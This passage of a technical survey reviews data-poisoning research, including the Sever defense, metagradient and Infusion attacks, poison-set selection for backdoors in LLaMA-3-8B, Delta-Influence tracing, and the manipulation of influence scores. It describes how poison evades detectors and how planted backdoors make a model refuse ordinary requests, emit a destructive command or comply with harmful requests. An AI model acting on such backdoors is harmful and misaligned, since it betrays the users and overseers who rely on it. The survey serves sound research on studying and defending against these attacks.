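Koh and colleagues doubted that better outlier detectors would solve the problem and hoped for defenses with provable guarantees. They singled out one recent algorithm as worth attacking. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, look for points whose gradients push the model in a common direction. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a model on all the data.
2. Compute each training point's loss gradient gᵢ at the learned parameters and subtract the average gradient ḡ.
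3. Find the direction v in which these centred gradients vary most.
4. Score each point by ((gᵢ − ḡ)·v)², remove the highest-scoring points, and retrain.

For a small group of points to move the model far, their gradients have to be large and point in similar directions. Concentrating the poison, which fools the k-NN detector, could therefore make it easier for Sever to find. Sever's theoretical guarantee is that the gradient of the true loss at the final parameters will be on the order of σ√ε, where σ bounds how much the clean gradients vary. This bound does not grow with the number of parameters, unlike the error of many older robust methods.

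Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on Enron with many versions of the attacks by Koh and colleagues. At 1% poison, Sever's worst test error was 7.34%, while the worst results for the other defenses ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. At 3% poison, Sever's error was at most 7% in 42 of 48 attacks but reached 13.53% in the worst case. In the other six attacks, the model at first classified some of the poisoned points correctly, so their gradients were zero and Sever could not detect them until it had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six.

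These results are good, but the test was easier for the defense than a real attack would be. Diakonikolas and colleagues set the number of points to remove using the true poisoned fraction, which a defender would not normally know, and they added the third round after seeing two rounds fail. They selected the attacks that hurt Sever most, but the attack algorithm was not designed to evade it.

A later attack on regression models, which predict numbers instead of classes, did get past Sever. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, maximize

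α × (validation loss) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection),

after scaling the two terms to similar sizes. A low α keeps the poisoned points close to the clean data. The attacker does not need to know which defense is in use, and estimates the gradient by differentiating through a shortened training run instead of inverting the Hessian.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested Sever and two other defenses on four datasets, including loan interest rates and house prices. With α = 0.1, most defenses left the model with more error than no defense, because they removed genuine points and kept the poison. Each hidden point does less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. The study considers attackers who control a substantial share of the data, for example through compromised sensors, so its results do not show that 3% poison would defeat Sever on a spam filter.

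## 2019 to 2026: neural networks, language models and detection

Deep networks generally lack the strictly convex loss that the influence formula requires, and their training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that researchers can still apply the formula to such networks, but without any guarantee that the answer is correct. Approximating the inverse Hessian usually reduces accuracy further.

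Basu, Pope and Feizi called influence functions in deep learning "fragile" in the title of a 2020 paper. In 2022, Bae and colleagues argued that for neural networks, the estimates match how the model would change if it adjusted to the reweighted example while staying close to its current parameters and predictions, rather than the effect of retraining. This suggests that an attack based on influence functions should work best when the victim retrains only briefly.

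In 2020, Fang, Gong and Liu applied the attack beyond classifiers, using influence functions to craft fake user profiles that poison recommender systems.

### Differentiating through training

Engstrom and colleagues avoid the inverse Hessian. Training is a sequence of computed steps, so the chain rule can give the exact effect of every training pixel on the final loss. They call this a metagradient. The influence formula is used to estimate, from the trained model, how the minimum of the training loss would move, whereas a metagradient is calculated through the steps the optimizer took.

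The main obstacle is memory, because the calculation runs backwards from the last training step and needs the model's state at every step. The Replay algorithm stores a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training with the same data order and randomness. For T steps, it stores on the order of k log_k T states and runs training 1 + log_k T times, where the user chooses k. With k = 10 and T = 1,000, it stores about 30 states and runs training four times.

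For ordinary training routines, the metagradients were often infinite or useless, because the trained model responded erratically to small changes in the data. Engstrom and colleagues therefore modified the routine so that its results varied more smoothly, for example by replacing max pooling with average pooling and scaling down the output of the last layer.

They then ran an indiscriminate attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attacker could replace 1,000 of the 40,000 training images, along with their labels, with any valid images. In each round, they trained a new model from a random start and raised or lowered each poisoned pixel's value according to the sign of the metagradient, much as Koh and Liang had done with the influence gradient. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The strongest earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, lowered it by less than one percentage point. Like the KKT attack,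 Gradient Cancelling first picks a bad model and then looks for data that would produce it.

A real attacker could not choose a smooth training routine for the victim. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a model on the same poisoned data with a standard routine, accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

They did not test an influence-based attack, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from using exact gradients. The earlier influence attacks also faced limits that this one did not, since the 2017 attack had to keep its changes invisible and the 2018 attack had to pass filters. Metagradients also require a lot of computation, because differentiating through a backward pass takes two to three times as many operations as the pass itself.

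### Infusion

*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) returned to the 2017 formula and applied it to networks in which every layer is trainable. It replaced the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related measure of curvature that has no negative eigenvalues, and, as Koh and Liang did for their small network, added a small constant to the diagonal.

This matrix is still far too large to write out, so they approximate it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's curvature from two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have about 69 billion entries, while the two small ones have about 520,000 in total.

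The main experiment was a targeted attack on a small residual network (a common type of image classifier) trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs, or passes through the data. For each test image and target class, the attack used EK-FAC to find the 100 training images whose removal should most help the target class. It then altered their pixels in 50 small steps along the influence gradient. Rosser and colleagues describe these changes as imperceptible. They then restored the model from the end of the ninth epoch and reran the tenth on the altered data.

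The attack made the target class more probable in all 2,000 trials, by 23 percentage points on average. The trials paired each of 200 test images with all ten classes, so the target was already the model's top prediction in 10% of trials. After the attack, it was the top prediction in 37%. Of the 1,800 trials in which the model initially predicted another class, the attack changed the top prediction to the target in 547, or 30%.

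Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the changes matters. Altering the 100 images that EK-FAC picked worked much better than altering 100 random ones. A cruder attack, which replaced the 100 images with copies of the test image under the wrong label, was stronger overall, although Infusion matched it in some trials. The copies would be much easier for a person to spot.

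Poison transferred weakly between architectures. Poison computed on a simple convolutional network generally worked better against the residual network than the other way round. Charts of these tests commonly show shifts of 20 to 50 percentage points, but they show the best result for each pair of classes, so typical shifts were probably smaller.

The attack also weakened as the victim retrained for more epochs, from one up to all ten. This fits Bae and colleagues' account, since a model trained from scratch need not stay near the parameters at which the attacker computed the influence. This seriously limits the attack, because a victim who collects poisoned data will often train on it from the start. Rosser and colleagues see no good evidence that such attacks would survive full pretraining or later fine-tuning.

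### Infusion on text

Rosser and colleagues next attacked small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They had trained these transformers to apply Caesar ciphers, which shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The attack was meant to make the model use a different shift from the one in the prompt. In one example, the wrong shift became more likely, but the model still gave the right one a high probability.

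Across 1,517 trials, the attack's success depended on what the model had already learned. With a 26-letter alphabet, the attack worked better when the difference between the two shifts shared a factor with 26. Because 29 is prime, no such differences exist with a 29-letter alphabet, and the attack was generally weaker there. Rosser and colleagues conclude that the method mainly amplifies patterns already present in the model. These trials altered the model's internal representation of the text, which an outside attacker could not do.

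A more realistic test edited actual words to attack a model with about 8 million parameters, trained on 2.1 million children's stories. The attack changed about a tenth of the text in each of 100 stories to make the model favour one animal's name where another belonged. In most of 90 trials, the probabilities moved in the intended direction, and the chosen animal's probability rose more than those of eight other animals. But it overtook the correct animal at only about 0.1% of the relevant positions. The model was also tiny by current standards, and it was retrained for only the last 1,000 steps.

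### Choosing examples for a backdoor

An attacker can also use influence scores to choose which examples to poison, changing them only by adding a trigger and a target response. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, studied how much this choice matters when someone fine-tunes a language model on partly poisoned data. Their main tests used three backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The backdoors made the model refuse ordinary requests, output a destructive command, or agree to harmful requests.

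The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were poisoned, even though the model, clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples stayed the same. A defender who tests only randomly chosen sets of poisoned examples could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

The usual way to choose is to score each example separately and take the highest scorers. Muhamed and colleagues identify two reasons why this falls short. The scores may be inaccurate, because they rely on gradients at one version of the model, while fine-tuning moves it elsewhere. Better influence estimates could reduce this error. But even perfect scores would miss the ways in which examples affect one another. The success of a set S can be written as

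R(S) = c + Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …,

where zᵢ is 1 if example i is in the set and 0 otherwise. Adding up individual scores captures only the aᵢ terms. If bᵢⱼ is negative, examples i and j partly duplicate each other, and if it is positive, they work better together than their separate effects suggest.

These interactions were large. For the refusal backdoor, the researchers built a set one example at a time, testing every possible addition and keeping the best. The success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that did best individually reached 49% together, and copies of the single best example reached 0%.

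The two-point theorem of 2018 does not apply when an attacker picks from a list of examples for fine-tuning a language model. The theorem assumes that the loss is convex and that the attacker can place the points anywhere in the feasible set, and neither is true in this case.

Muhamed and colleagues instead trained a separate model to predict how well a whole set would work, and checked its best suggestions with real fine-tuning runs. The average success rate was 77%, which they reported as 30 percentage points above the strongest influence baselines. However, their method used 1,500 fine-tuning runs, while the influence baselines used only ten. The table compares the methods with 1,500 runs each. The influence method shown is based on TRAK, which compresses gradients with random projections so that influence estimates take less computation.

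| Method | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK with text similarity | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Best of 1,500 random sets | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Learned scorer of whole sets | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

The lead over the influence method, which on average does no better than random search, shrinks to 21 points. Influence scores seem more useful to an attacker limited to a few runs. On a smaller model, TRAK reached 36% success with ten runs.

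When the researchers expanded TRAK's pool of candidate examples for the smaller model from 900 to 50,000, the scores of the chosen sets rose, but actual success fell from 36% to 16%. The larger search seems to have selected examples whose influence TRAK overestimated.

The study did not test the chosen sets against active defenses, and it covers fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The main tests poisoned a fairly high fraction of the data, 2% to 5%. Doubling the clean data stopped the attack completely under one training method, but under another it still reached 71% in some runs.

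### Tracing poison from one wrong prediction

Influence functions traced an error to its cause well in Koh and Liang's hospital example, which used a simple model and involved no attacker. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Influence*, found that standard influence scores often fail to trace deliberate poison in deep networks. Their method, *Δ-Influence*, starts from a single test image that the poison has affected and works as follows:

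1. Use EK-FAC to score how much each training image supports the wrong prediction.
2. Give the test image a random label, alter it by blurring, rotating or changing its colours, and compute the scores again.
3. Repeat this with several alterations, and flag the training images whose scores drop sharply under nearly all of them.
4. Remove the flagged images and retrain.

The idea is that a poisoned image supports one particular link between an input and a wrong label. When that link is broken, the image's score drops sharply, while the scores of clean images show no consistent pattern. Changing only the label found most of the poison but flagged many more clean images than changing both the label and the picture. Changing only the picture missed much of the poison.

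Li and colleagues tested the method on a residual network with three existing attacks. BadNet adds a small patch to some training images and gives them a wrong label. Frequency Trigger does the same with a faint pattern across the whole image. Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching attack, alters images imperceptibly and keeps their correct labels. The researchers poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and 0.25% of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, but BadNet needed 0.7% of CIFAR-100 to work.

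The table compares Δ-Influence with plain EK-FAC scores. "Found" is the share of poisoned images that the method flagged, and "correct" is the share of flagged images that were poisoned.

| Dataset and attack | EK-FAC found | EK-FAC correct | Δ-Influence found | Δ-Influence correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Frequency Trigger | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
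| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100, Frequency Trigger | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% |

Retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% in all six cases. EK-FAC and activation clustering, which looks for a suspicious subgroup in the network's internal features, each achieved this in three cases. The other baselines were TRAK, spectral signatures (which look for outliers in the same features) and a detector of unusual frequency patterns.

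Most of the images that Δ-Influence flags are clean. To catch the 500 images that the Frequency Trigger attack poisoned in CIFAR-10, it flagged about 3,800 images, while EK-FAC flagged about 17,000, or a third of the dataset. Removing too many clean images makes the retrained model worse. On Imagenette, a small set of larger photographs, both methods removed the BadNet attack, but accuracy after retraining was 79.7% with Δ-Influence and 68.7% with EK-FAC.

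On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only a fifth of the Witches' Brew poison, but removing the images it flagged stopped the attack. The attack remained fully effective when the other four fifths of the poison were removed instead. Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of the poisoned images make the attack work. The comparison isn't quite even, because the flagged set also contained many clean images and the other set contained none.

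Δ-Influence requires the defender to have already found an affected input. Starting from a known poisoned training image instead left the Witches' Brew attack fully effective on CIFAR-10. None of the three attacks was designed to evade Δ-Influence, so the results may not hold against an attacker who knows about it.

For language models, the closest evidence comes from work on harmful data that no attacker planted. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) look for fine-tuning examples whose gradients point in the same direction as those of unsafe responses. They leave out the curvature correction, since they need only a ranking, and use only the last four blocks of the network. This let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. Removing the top-ranked 20% of a public fine-tuning dataset cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak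 attack by up to 22%.

Reddy and colleagues also ran a test closer to tracing poison. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, so they took such harmful answers and ranked the code examples by gradient similarity to them. A random insecure example ranked above a random secure one 86.5% of the time for one model but only 60.4% for another, compared with 50% by chance.

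### Manipulating influence scores

All these methods assume that the model is the unaltered result of training. *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that whoever trains a model can change its influence scores as desired by slightly altering the model. This is not data poisoning, because the training data stay the same, but it matters to anyone who traces poison through a model that someone else trained.

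An earlier version of the work, *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024), gives detailed results for logistic regression on image features. The manipulator tried to make a randomly chosen training image the most influential, as a data seller might if payment depended on influence. This worked for 64% to 88% of the images, depending on the dataset, and lowered test accuracy by at most three percentage points. Yadav and colleagues also proved that some datasets contain images that no logistic regression model can make the most influential.

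A simpler manipulation multiplies all the model's weights by a positive constant. In a two-class logistic regression without an intercept, this changes no predictions, because the sign of each output stays the same. But it changes the model's confidence in each prediction, which affects the influence scores. When Yadav and colleagues used the altered influence scores to reweight the training data for a new model, a standard measure of unfairness between groups rose by up to 16%.

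They did not test whether a manipulator could hide poisoned examples by lowering their scores, though the same approach might work. One defense they suggest is to check whether the model is at a minimum of its training loss, as the influence formula assumes. For a strictly convex loss, this check would expose the rescaled model. It would be harder to apply to deep networks, because even honest developers often stop training them before they reach a minimum.
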